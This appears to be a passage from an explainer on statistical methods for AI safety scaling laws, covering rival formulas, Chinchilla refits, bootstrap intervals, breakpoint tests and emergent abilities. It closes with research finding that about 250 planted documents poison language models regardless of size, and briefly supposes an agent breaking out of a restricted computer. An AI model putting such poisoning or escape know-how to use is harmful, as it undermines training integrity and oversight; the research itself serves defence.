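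If researchers can't test more model sizes, they should report the forecast from every formula that fits about equally well. When setting a safety limit, the spread between those forecasts usually matters more than which formula fits best. The same problem arises with METR's time horizons, since several growth curves can fit the same data.

### What other sciences learned

Before this problem arose in AI safety, many physicists, biologists and social scientists plotted their data on logarithmic axes, saw a roughly straight line and concluded that the data followed a power law. Clauset and colleagues proposed a stricter procedure. They fit a power law to the data, generate artificial data sets from it and fit a power law to each one. They reject the power law if no more than a tenth of the artificial data sets are at least as far from their own fits as the real data are from theirs. Otherwise,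 they compare it with rivals such as the lognormal.

They applied this to 24 data sets that earlier researchers had thought followed power laws. Seven failed, including earthquake intensities and links to websites. The other 17 were consistent with a power law, but only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, fit it well and had no plausible rival. The procedure could rule out the lognormal in only one of the 24. With 100 observations or fewer, artificial data from lognormal and exponential distributions usually passed as power laws too.

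The choice matters most for extrapolation, as it did with the invented laboratory's two formulas. Clauset and colleagues warn that curves indistinguishable within the data can give vastly different frequencies for rare, large events.

In 2012 Stumpf and Porter went further in *Critical Truths About Power Laws*, arguing that most reported power laws lack statistical support. They wrote that even the statistically successful ones offer "little more than anecdotal value", a line Johnston quotes in *Pondering the power law*. The blog post *Rah Power Laws* objects to their statement that the "overwhelming majority" of the power laws examined had failed testing, and goes back to the study they cite, by Clauset and colleagues, in which seven of 24 failed. The objection is fair about the count, but passing the test did not show that the power law was right, and in most cases a rival formula had not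 been ruled out.

The longest argument over rival formulas has been about networks. A network is scale-free if the share of its nodes with k connections falls as a power of k. Many researchers believed that most real networks, from the internet to protein interactions, were scale-free. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 928 network data sets. They found that 4 per cent met their strictest definition and 49 per cent did not meet even the weakest. The lognormal fitted better than the power law in 48 per cent of the data sets and worse in 12 per cent, and the comparison was inconclusive in the rest. Information criteria led to similar conclusions.

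Some critics replied that the definition was too strict. In *Scale-free Networks Well Done*, Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) compare looking for pure power laws to expecting Newton's laws to look perfect in a world with friction. They allow any distribution whose tail approaches a power law, with slowly varying deviations, and count 49 per cent of the undirected networks they examined as power-law. They also show that this looser claim can't be tested in the usual sense, because at any finite sample size some distributions look as if they belong to the class when they don't, and others the reverse.

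Other researchers attribute the deviations to the limited size of real networks. In *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019) drew random sub-networks containing a quarter, a half and three quarters of the nodes. If a network is scale-free apart from the cut-off that its size imposes, rescaling should make the curves for all these sizes coincide. Many of the roughly 200 networks passed this test, but infrastructure, transport and social networks often deviated.

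Another objection is that the tests assume independent observations, so correlated data can lead to a false rejection (*Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, 2019). *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) adds that the test rejects the law and the independence assumption together, so the result doesn't show which of them was wrong.

*Rare and everywhere* (Holme, 2019) traces much of the dispute to two meanings of the claim. One camp was describing finite networks as they are, and the other was describing what a network would approach if it grew forever by the same process. Safety researchers can avoid this confusion by saying which they mean. A claim about models between 1 and 100 billion parameters can be tested on such models, but a claim about the limit of very large models also needs support from theory, since no finite set of model sizes can confirm or refute it.

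In memory research, rival formulas can fit almost equally well and still lead to different conclusions. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* compares formulas on four sets of data about how quickly people forget. Every formula had an R² of at least 0.97, and their average AIC values lay within two points of each other. A power function fitted Ebbinghaus's own data best, while a sum of two exponentials was best by about eight AIC points on one of the newer sets. In *Effect of levels-of-processing on rates of forgetting*, people studied words either for meaning or for sound. A power function, which fitted somewhat better, indicated that the two groups of memories faded at different rates (p < 0.001), but a logarithmic function showed no significant difference (p = 0.75).

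### Power laws made by averaging

Averaging can create a power law, so even one that passes every test can mislead readers about its cause. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* describes a reanalysis by Heathcote and colleagues of data from 475 people learning new skills. An exponential curve fitted more than 80 per cent of individual cases better than a power law did, but averaging across people biased the results towards a power law. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) examined 25,280 individual curves and found that several power laws joined end to end explained them better than the single smooth power law usually seen in averages.

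The same thing happens when language models make repeated attempts at a set of problems. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. But earlier researchers had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in k. (When success is common, this quantity is almost equal to the failure rate.) In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference using data from seven models, each with up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. They found that failure did fall exponentially on each problem, and that the power law came from the mixture of easy and hard problems.

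For example, if the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k. This is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is close to a power law with exponent −1. The average is 10 per cent after 9 attempts and 1 per cent after 99. The failure rate on a single problem with p = 0.1 falls from 39 per cent after 9 attempts to 0.003 per cent after 99. The average falls more slowly because the model soon solves the easy problems, leaving those with p around 1/k or less.

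Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), then for large k the average follows k^(−b), because

∫ e^(−kp)·C·p^(b−1) dp = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant once b is fixed. They also prove the converse, under mild conditions: if the average follows this power law, the difficulties must have this heavy tail of nearly impossible problems.

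The exponent therefore depends on the mix of problems as much as on the model. If someone removed every problem with p below 1 per cent, the power law would eventually give way to an exponential fall, even with the same model. Knowing the mechanism also helps with prediction. On artificial data with a known exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated it by fitting the distribution of difficulties instead of a line. They report that this reduced the relative error about tenfold.

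### Sums that steepen with scale

Adding power laws creates a different error, and for safety it is in the dangerous direction. Suppose the invented laboratory needs 90·N^0.6 safety examples for one kind of failure and 10·N^1.2 for another, where N is the number of parameters in billions.

| Model size (billions) | First kind | Second kind | Total | Fitted power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 94 |
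| 4 | 207 | 53 | 260 | 276 |
| 16 | 475 | 279 | 754 | 812 |
| 64 | 1,091 | 1,470 | 2,562 | 2,388 |
| 4,096 | 13,233 | 216,187 | 229,420 | about 61,000 |

A power law fitted to the first four totals has an exponent of 0.78 and an R² of 0.997. By Canale's criterion, that would mean scaling helps. But the local slope of the true total passes 1 at about 124 billion parameters, less than twice the size of the largest model in the fit, and keeps rising towards 1.2. At 4,096 billion parameters, the laboratory would need nearly four times as many examples as its law predicts.

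Canale proves that this happens with any sum of power laws that have positive coefficients and different exponents. On logarithmic axes, the local slope of the total is an average of the separate exponents, weighted by each term's share of the total. As N grows, the terms with larger exponents make up a larger share, so the slope can only rise. Its rate of increase equals the weighted variance of the exponents, which is never negative. A least-squares slope is an average of the local slopes within the fitted range, so it must be lower than the slope at the top of that range and at every larger size.

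The same proof applies to quantities that fall with size, because an offset is a power law with an exponent of zero. This is why the plain fit in the six-point example was too low at a trillion parameters. The straight-line forecast is too low whether the quantity grows with size or, like a failure rate, shrinks.

The result does not hold for every mixture. Canale notes that if one kind of failure levels off or disappears in larger models, a fit to small models can overestimate the later slope. He recommends reporting the slopes between neighbouring sizes, especially the last one, alongside the overall exponent. In the example, these slopes are 0.69, 0.77 and 0.88, a clear sign that the overall exponent of 0.78 will not hold at larger sizes. In his pilot on Qwen2.5 models, the computing power needed to correct risky stated dispositions grew as N^0.48 over the whole range, but the local slopes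 approached 1 at the largest sizes.

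## Estimating the parameters and their uncertainty

After choosing a formula, researchers have to estimate its constants. In the six-point example, the best fit for the formula with an offset was 3.98 + 16.05·N^(−0.495). The offset of 3.98 per cent matters most for safety, so the laboratory needs to know how far off this estimate could be.

### The usual procedure

A plain power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and a short calculation gives the best-fitting line exactly. That calculation no longer works with an offset, or with a second input as in the Chinchilla formula, so a computer has to search for the constants. The standard procedure comes from Hoffmann and colleagues.

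1. Measure the misfit. For each training run, r is the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the measured loss, so an r of 0.01 means a miss of about 1 per cent. The Huber loss, a measure of misfit, is r²/2 if r is no larger than a small constant δ in either direction, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise. The total over all runs is the number to minimise.
2. Choose starting points. Hoffmann and colleagues used five values each for α, β and ln E, and six each for ln A and ln B, which makes 4,500 combinations.
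3. Search downhill from each starting point. An optimiser called L-BFGS adjusts the constants to reduce the misfit and stops when the improvement becomes negligible. The researcher keeps the best result.
4. Bootstrap. The researcher draws as many runs as there are in the data, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all. The researcher then refits the formula, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the refitted values of a constant form its 95 per cent interval.

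With the usual δ of 0.001, a run that misses by 10 per cent counts about ten times as much as one that misses by 1 per cent. Under least squares it would count a hundred times as much, and a single failed run could pull the whole curve towards it. Starting the fit from many points guards against local minima, which are sets of constants that fit better than any nearby set but worse than some distant one.

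### Intervals from a handful of models

The bootstrap needs more data than most safety studies have. If the laboratory bootstraps its six points, a quarter of the resamples will contain three or fewer different sizes. A formula with three constants can usually fit three points exactly, so those refits can't be used to estimate scatter.

With so few points, it is better to profile the constant of interest. The laboratory fixes the offset at some value, finds the a and b that fit best, records the squared error, and repeats this for other offsets. For six points and three constants, an approximate 95 per cent interval includes every offset whose squared error is at most 1 + 10.1/3, or 4.4, times the minimum. The 10.1 comes from the F distribution, used here as Student's t was for slopes.

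| Offset (%) | Best a | Best b | Squared error | Forecast at a trillion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 17.7 | 0.41 | 0.024 | 3.8 |
| 3.98 | 16.05 | 0.495 | 0.0056 | 4.5 |
| 5.0 | 14.5 | 0.58 | 0.025 | 5.3 |

The interval for the offset therefore runs from about 2.7 to 5.0 per cent. If the safety limit were 5 per cent, the laboratory could not tell whether a trillion-parameter model would meet it, even if it were certain the formula was right.

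Small samples are common in scaling-law research generally. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers. Among those that gave the number of data points behind a law, most had fewer than 50, and the smallest number was four.

### The Chinchilla correction

A large sample does not guarantee a correct fit, as the Chinchilla formula itself turned out to show. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to work out how model size should grow with computing power. Two of them found the best model at each budget and drew a line through the results. The third derived the answer from the fitted formula. At the best split of a budget, the gain from a slightly larger model equals the cost of having slightly less text:

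α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

Since N times D is proportional to computing power C, the best N grows as C^a, with a = β/(α + β). If a is 0.5, model size and training text should grow at the same rate. The first two methods gave about 0.5, but the third gave 0.454.

Hoffmann and colleagues had not published their measurements as a table, so Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered them from a chart. Each run was a dot whose position gave the model's size and computing power, and whose colour gave its loss to within about 0.01. Of the 245 runs they recovered, they left out five that had unusually high losses and very little text for their size.

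| Constant | Reported | Refitted | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The refitted B is five times the reported one, but the larger β and E largely offset this within the range of the data. For a very large model trained on 100 billion tokens, the two sets of constants predict losses of 2.00 and 2.01. At 10 trillion tokens, well beyond the data, they predict 1.77 and 1.85. Only the differences in E and β were statistically significant when tested one at a time.

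The reported uncertainty was even less plausible than the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455. In their refit to 240 runs, Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80 per cent interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times the reported width. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so the reported precision would have required 2,500 (50²) times as many runs, or 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

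One of the original paper's lead authors explained that the team had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. This made each improvement in the loss several hundred times smaller, so the optimiser stopped before it reached the minimum. The bootstrap refits also stopped early, close to where they had started, so the refitted constants hardly varied and the interval was extremely narrow.

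The other cause was rounding. The paper printed β as 0.28, although comments in its source files gave 0.2849. This small difference matters because β is the exponent of a very large number. For 100 billion tokens, rounding multiplies the data penalty by (10^11)^0.0049, an increase of about 13 per cent. This accounted for most of the poor fit that Besiroglu and colleagues had first noticed. When they restored the missing digits, the fit improved greatly but was still significantly worse than their own.

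The refit does not change the main advice to grow model size and training data at the same rate. The refitted a of 0.513 is consistent with that advice and with the first two methods. The refit also resolves a contradiction. The published constants implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20, and the refitted constants imply about 20. The predicted loss is still lower for Chinchilla (1.97) than for Gopher (2.00), although the gap is less than half of what the published constants give.

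The estimates are less precise than they had seemed. For budgets of 10^26 operations or more, the refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The constants also depend on a few unusual runs. Including the five that Besiroglu and colleagues left out raises β from 0.37 to 0.45 and makes B six times larger.

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, largely removed the objection that the wide interval came from errors in reading colours off a chart. A chart stored as vector graphics contains the coordinates of every dot, and their software decodes them. They recovered 115 runs from a different Chinchilla chart, in which height showed the loss, and refitted the formula. Their estimate of a was about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide. Because they reanalysed the original experiments, their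 result confirms the arithmetic but does not show whether new training runs would give the same answer.

Sun and Xiao could also reproduce the narrow interval by starting every bootstrap refit from the solution they had already found, which is a common way to save time. When Li and colleagues started a search on the recovered Chinchilla data from the published constants, it ended almost where it began, even though the full grid of starting points led to a better fit. Besiroglu and colleagues also left the grid out of their bootstrap, but they used a different optimiser and ran it until it converged. A researcher can check for this problem by restarting some refits from distant points with a stricter stopping rule. If the interval widens, the original one was too narrow.

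### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann found different exponents

Kaplan and colleagues got a raw value of 0.88 for the exponent a, which they corrected to 0.73 to account for batch size, the amount of text a model processes in each training step. Hoffmann and colleagues found about 0.5 and attributed the difference to the earlier team's learning-rate schedule, but later work found that the schedule explained little of it.

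Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, first reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed the set-up one step at a time. They used over 900 training runs, with 16 model sizes from 5 to 901 million parameters. These are their results on one of two datasets:

| Set-up | Exponent a | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.835 | 0.82 to 0.85 |
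| Count the last layer's computing power | 0.706 | 0.69 to 0.72 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.59 to 0.62 |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 | 0.56 to 0.59 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 0.49 to 0.50 |

When Kaplan and colleagues counted computing power, they left out the last layer, which turns a model's internal state into predictions of the next token. This understated the total by roughly 10 per cent for larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest. Their warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises gradually, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the model's size. For some small models, that was longer than the entire optimal training run. Their fixed batch size also left small models with only a few hundred training steps.

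All three problems changed the exponent because they were worst for small models. On logarithmic axes, an error concentrated at one end tilts the line, while an error that affects every size by the same percentage only moves it up or down. The invented laboratory would make the same mistake if it tuned its safety training badly for the smallest models. Their failure rates would be too high, so the decline with size would look too steep and the forecast for large models would be too optimistic.

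Neither the fit nor the bootstrap showed that the set-up was wrong. Every line in the table has an R² of at least 0.993, and the first bootstrap interval is only 0.03 wide, but correcting the set-up moved the exponent by 0.34.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They concentrated on embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each token in a model's vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues excluded these from their counts and Hoffmann and colleagues included them. Pearce and Song found that the two counts are related approximately by

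N_total = N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

where N is the count without embeddings. A model with a million other parameters has nearly five million embedding parameters, while for a model with a billion the embeddings add less than 5 per cent. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, rewrote it in terms of N and simulated models of the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had used. A power law fitted to the simulated results had an exponent of 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. The underlying relationship is curved at those sizes, so the exponent describes only that stretch of it.

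They then trained five tiny models as a check. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 with the embeddings left out.

The two papers agree that counting contributed to the gap and that the learning-rate schedule did not explain it. Porian and colleagues give the fuller account, because they also explain the raw exponent of 0.88 and their experiments used about a thousand times as much computing power. In their reproduction, counting the last layer removed just over a third of the gap, and the warm-up and tuning accounted for most of the rest.

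Switching counts would change the invented laboratory's exponent of −0.25 by less than 0.01, if Pearce and Song's relation held for its models, because the smallest of them has 250 million parameters. The choice of count would matter more in a study that included very small models.

### Fits that agree on the data and disagree on the forecast

Even if the set-up is sound and the optimiser converges, very different curves may fit the same data almost equally well. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) calls this the Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman took from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

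Their clearest example uses ten artificial measurements spread over a 10,000-fold range of computing power, with 2 per cent noise. They fitted a power law with an offset and found two sets of constants whose misfits were both within 1 per cent of the minimum. They then extended both curves to 300 times the largest budget in the data, where one curve requires 74.6 times as much computing power as the other to reach the same loss.

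The disagreement is smaller when expressed as loss. At that scale, all the fits within 1 per cent of the best predict losses between 0.12 and 0.24, a factor of two. Because the curves are shallow, a modest difference in predicted loss corresponds to a huge difference in the computing power needed to reach a given loss. A developer asking when a model will cross a fixed safety limit would face the larger uncertainty, the one in computing power.

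Mlodozeniec and Frei designed this case to be ambiguous. The true curve was two power laws joined at a bend, which the fitted formula can only approximate. But 1 per cent is a very strict tolerance. For a least-squares fit with three constants and ten points, an ordinary 95 per cent confidence region would include fits with up to 2.9 times the minimum squared error. The ambiguity is therefore largely ordinary statistical uncertainty. A bootstrap run to convergence should show part of this uncertainty, which is hidden when only the best curve is reported.

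They also examined four real scaling ladders, with between 81 and 149 training runs each. The ladders came from the Chinchilla paper, the Llama 3 paper, an open project called Delphi and researchers at Apple. For each ladder, they ran the standard fitting procedure from 3,125 starting points and searched for other constants that fitted the data at least as well as those it found. At 300 times the largest training budget, the most extreme of these fits differed in the computing power needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder.

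Part of that range comes from poor optimisation. The standard procedure's misfit was between 2 and 180 per cent above the minimum, depending on the ladder, and more sets of parameter values can match a worse fit. A finer grid of starting points generally narrowed the range, but not always. For Llama 3, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

### A range in place of a single curve

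Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting the range of forecasts from all the curves that fit nearly as well as the best one. They find this range using branch and bound, a method that can rule out whole regions of possible constants without trying every combination.

They first rewrite the formula so that raising any constant raises every prediction within the range of the data. For one input x, the formula becomes

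L = E + C·r^s

- s is ln(x/x_min), which is zero for the smallest run and positive for all the others.
- r is e^(−α), so a larger r means a slower decline.
- C is the height of the declining part at the smallest run.

Take a box of constants, meaning a range for each of E, C and r. The lowest prediction in the box comes from setting all three to their minimum, and the highest from setting all three to their maximum. Suppose these predictions are 2.8 and 3.2 for a run whose measured loss was 3.5. Every curve in the box then misses that run by at least 9 per cent. Adding up these minimum misses over all the runs gives a lower bound on the misfit of any curve in the box.

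1. Start with one box that contains every set of constants under consideration.
2. Split the most promising box in half, and test a curve from each half.
3. Discard a half if its unavoidable misfit is no better than the misfit of the best curve found so far.
4. Repeat until no remaining box could improve on the best curve by more than a chosen tolerance.

The result is a best fit with a guarantee that no other curve in the starting box fits much better. A second search finds the highest forecast for a larger model. It keeps every box that might contain a curve within the tolerance and splits the box with the highest possible forecast first. When all the curves in that box are close enough to the best fit, its top corner gives the upper end of the range. A similar search gives the lower end.

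For a formula with three constants, each end of the range took under a minute to calculate. That makes the method practical for most safety laws, which seldom have more. In the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of constants. For the five-constant Chinchilla formula, Mlodozeniec and Frei could certify the best fit, but certifying the ranges at the tolerances they needed would have taken too much computation. The 14-fold to 146-fold figures therefore come from an ordinary local search, and the true ranges could be wider. The guarantee also covers only the chosen formula and the existing measurements. It does not account for how the losses might vary with the random seed.

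### What a bootstrap interval leaves out

A bootstrap interval estimates how much the constants would vary if the researchers repeated the study with a new sample of runs of the same kind. It does not include several sources of error, because they stay the same in every resample.

- The formula. Every refit uses the same one. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a rival that also fits the data closely, and their errors differ much more when they extrapolate.
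- The training set-up. A warm-up that is too long for small models is too long in every resample. The same applies to the uneven training of Canale's text classifiers.
- The range of runs. Li and colleagues refitted three sets of data using only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter. At large budgets, the formula then recommended fewer than 18. When they used only runs with at least 22, it recommended more than 22. Leaving out their largest models also changed the recommendation considerably.
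- The fitting choices. Li and colleagues also varied the measure of misfit, the optimiser and the use of intermediate checkpoints. Each could change the fitted law, and the direction of the change was hard to predict.
- Links between runs, unless the researchers resample whole runs or families.

Researchers can estimate some of these errors by refitting the law under each reasonable choice and reporting the spread of results next to the bootstrap interval. To estimate errors from the training set-up, they have to retrain at least some of the models. Neither step would reveal an error caused by a choice that nobody has thought to vary, as happened for four years with Kaplan and colleagues' warm-up.

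## Testing a claimed threshold or phase boundary

A breakpoint is another constant that researchers fit to data, and it can easily mislead them because a program set to find a break will always return one. Suppose the invented laboratory trains eight models, doubling the size each time from 1 to 128 billion parameters. The failure rates follow a smooth curve with no break, 40 − x²/2 per cent, where x is the number of doublings. The rates are 40.0, 39.5, 38.0, 35.5, 32.0, 27.5, 22.0 and 15.5 per cent.

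The laboratory then fits a line that is flat up to a breakpoint and slopes downwards after it. The best fit puts the breakpoint at 5.5 billion parameters and has an R² of 0.99. If the laboratory had tested models only up to 16 billion parameters, the same procedure would have put the breakpoint at 2.8 billion, again with an R² of 0.99. A real break should stay in roughly the same place when the largest models are dropped and the line is refitted. This one moves because the fitted line is only approximating a gradual bend.

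### Telling a break from a bend

The most direct evidence comes from models close to the supposed break. In the first section's example of a threshold, the failure rate dropped from 19 per cent at 4 billion parameters to 3 per cent at 16 billion, and the laboratory had trained no models in between. The laboratory could train models with 5.7, 8 and 11.3 billion parameters. Failure rates of about 12, 8 and 5 per cent would lie on a steep but straight line on logarithmic axes. Rates of 19, 18 and 3 per cent would mean that the failure rate drops abruptly between 8 and 11.3 billion parameters.

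The researcher should run each of those models with several seeds, because a single unusual run next to a gap looks just like a threshold. They should also fit a smooth curve, such as an S-curve or a parabola, with about as many constants as the broken line, and compare the two using the rules for choosing between formulas.

A claimed break also needs an interval for its location, which the researcher can find by profiling the breakpoint, as the laboratory did with the offset in the six-point example. For the eight models above, the results are:

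| Break placed at (billions) | Squared error |
|---|---|
| 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 4 | 9.5 |
| 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 13.3 |

With eight points and three constants, an approximate 95 per cent interval includes every break location whose squared error is at most 2.3 times the minimum. Here the interval runs from about 3 to 8 billion parameters, even though the curve has no break. The calculation assumes that a break exists, so it can't replace the comparison with a smooth alternative.

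*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) describes a break with much better support, though it occurs during the training of a tiny model (about 600,000 parameters) rather than between models of different sizes. The model is given a string of characters that has K possible answers, plus a clue to which one is right. At first it gives each of the K answers equal probability, whatever the clue. In theory this should hold its loss at the natural logarithm of K, and the measured plateau was within a few per cent of that value for K from 3 to 36. After thousands of training steps, the model learns to use the clue and the loss drops to almost zero.

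Sahasrabudhe also examined the drop itself. Halfway through the wait, the model could not reliably handle any of 200 sampled strings. With ten possible answers per string, the share it could handle rose from under 5 per cent to over 80 per cent between about steps 1,400 and 2,400, so even this abrupt change took about a thousand steps.

The timing of the break is much less certain than its existence. Most of the results come from one seed. Where the experiment used three seeds, the standard deviation of the waiting time was between 22 and 71 per cent of its average. A forecast of the timing based on a single run could easily be wrong by half.

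To test a phase boundary, researchers need all of this along a whole line, with closely spaced points on both sides and several seeds at each. They also need to rule out a boundary that exists only because of the chosen pass mark. The first section's boundary separated models that fail on fewer than 5 per cent of requests from the rest, and such a line can be drawn even if the failure rate changes smoothly. Researchers can check for this by changing the pass mark. Under the laboratory's original law, y = 28.4·N^(−0.25), the failure rate falls to 6 per cent at about 500 billion parameters, 5 per cent at 1,040 billion and 4 per cent at 2,540 billion. If behaviour changed abruptly, all three marks would give nearly the same size.

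### Breaks found by searching

A researcher who picks the breakpoint by looking at the data needs a stricter test than one who named it beforehand, because the best-fitting of many candidate breaks will usually look convincing even in data with no break.

A test for a jump in the average level needs a higher critical value if the researcher searched for the jump's location. In the standard test, a statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level if the researcher named the location in advance. If the researcher searches the middle 70 per cent of the data and tests the best candidate, the critical value rises to nearly 9, as Andrews calculated in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (1993). A researcher who searched but still used 3.84 would find a significant break in about 40 per cent of data sets that had none. For the same reason,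 AIC and BIC are too lenient if they count a searched breakpoint as one ordinary constant.

Andrews's figures are for large samples. With a dozen models, it is safer to simulate:

1. Fit the best smooth rival to the real data.
2. Generate a thousand artificial data sets from that curve, with the same scatter as the real data.
3. Search each one for its best break, exactly as in the real data, and record how much the break improves the fit.
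4. Take the break seriously only if fewer than 5 per cent of the artificial data sets show an improvement as large as the real one.

The simulation covers only the search the researcher remembers making. Many people notice a jump in one of several outcomes, under one of several scoring rules, and forget the other outcomes and rules. New data solve this problem because the researcher can specify the threshold's location before collecting them.

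Some suspected breaks pass such a test. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, says METR's original report suggested that time horizons might have begun doubling faster in 2024, every three to five months. Only six data points supported the idea, and the post calls it pretty speculative. Models released later gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

Other claimed thresholds disappear when tested. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten AI agents, varied how many were instructed to behave in an aligned way, and measured an index of unhealthy group behaviour. In the first study, of 150 simulations, adding aligned agents lowered the index in English and raised it in Japanese. Pilot data had suggested that the index would jump rather than change gradually.

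In the second study, which had 1,174 simulations in 16 languages, a piecewise fit did no better than a straight line. The two AIC differences were 1.5 and −1.9, so each formula fit slightly better once, by less than the usual margin of 2. A second index, which measured a split between what agents expressed and what they did, still rose gradually with the share of aligned agents in 15 of the 16 languages.

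If the threshold differed between languages, averaging across them would produce a slope, so this result is mainly evidence against a single threshold common to all languages. That is still enough to reject the pilot's jump as a general rule. A developer who had capped the share of aligned agents just below that jump would have been relying on noise.

### How scoring creates jumps

A scoring rule can turn steady progress into an apparent threshold. Exact-match scoring, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, is the best-known case. If an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability p, the chance that the whole answer is right is p^10.

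| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.107 |
| 0.85 | 0.197 |
| 0.90 | 0.349 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 |

Accuracy per token rises by less than a fifth, while the exact-match score rises more than fivefold. The jump looks even sharper from a lower starting accuracy. At 0.6 per token, the exact-match score is 0.6 per cent, and a model at that level has a better than even chance of getting every question wrong on a test of 100. A plain power law in which the error per token halves with every sixteenfold increase in size could produce a score of zero for a model with 60 million parameters, 11 per cent for one with a billion and 60 per cent for one with 256 billion.

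If token errors are not independent, and a model tends to get all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, the exact-match score can be as high as the accuracy per token, and the curve is less steep.

This arithmetic was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) used the term for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and gave many examples in which scores stayed near chance and then rose sharply. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, tests on small models give no warning.

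Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often came from the scoring. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many tokens of the answer were wrong, the sudden rise became gradual. With a larger test, the small models scored better than chance even on exact match. In BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade. The researchers also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

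Wei answered that for some tasks people care about the all-or-nothing score, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. This is a fair reply, and it applies even more strongly to safety. An AI agent that must complete ten steps in a row to break out of a restricted computer doesn't break out if it completes only nine. But the two positions are compatible. If success per step improves smoothly, researchers can forecast it and calculate when the ten-step success rate will become worrying. They lose this warning only if they record just the complete successes.

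Other work found jumps that rescoring did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, and the pattern remained with a continuous score. The choice of score explains many reported thresholds, but researchers have to check each case.

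*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao et al., 2025) suggests that differences between random seeds can also make a gradual change look like a threshold. Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of small models on artificial tasks, changing only the seed. On some tasks, the results fell into two clusters because each run either learned the general rule or did not. The chance of learning the rule changed gradually as models grew.

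Training only one seed per model size can make a gradual change in the chance of success look like a sharp threshold. Suppose a successful run scores 90 per cent and an unsuccessful one 10, and the chance of success at five sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. The average score then rises evenly from 18 to 82 per cent. With one seed per size, every point is at 10 or 90, and a typical chart shows a sharp jump whose location depends on luck. Averaging over seeds can also mislead, because the average at the middle size is 50 per cent but no single model scores that. For a developer who will train one large model, the useful forecast is the probability that the run succeeds, so researchers should publish the score of every run.

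### A claimed constant

Sometimes the surprising claim is that a quantity stays the same as models grow. Data poisoning means planting documents in a model's training data to make it misbehave later. Souly and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), found that about 250 documents were enough at every model size they tested. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

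The experiment used models with 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. It tested 100, 250 and 500 planted documents, with three seeds for each set-up. At every model size, 250 documents worked reliably and 100 did not.

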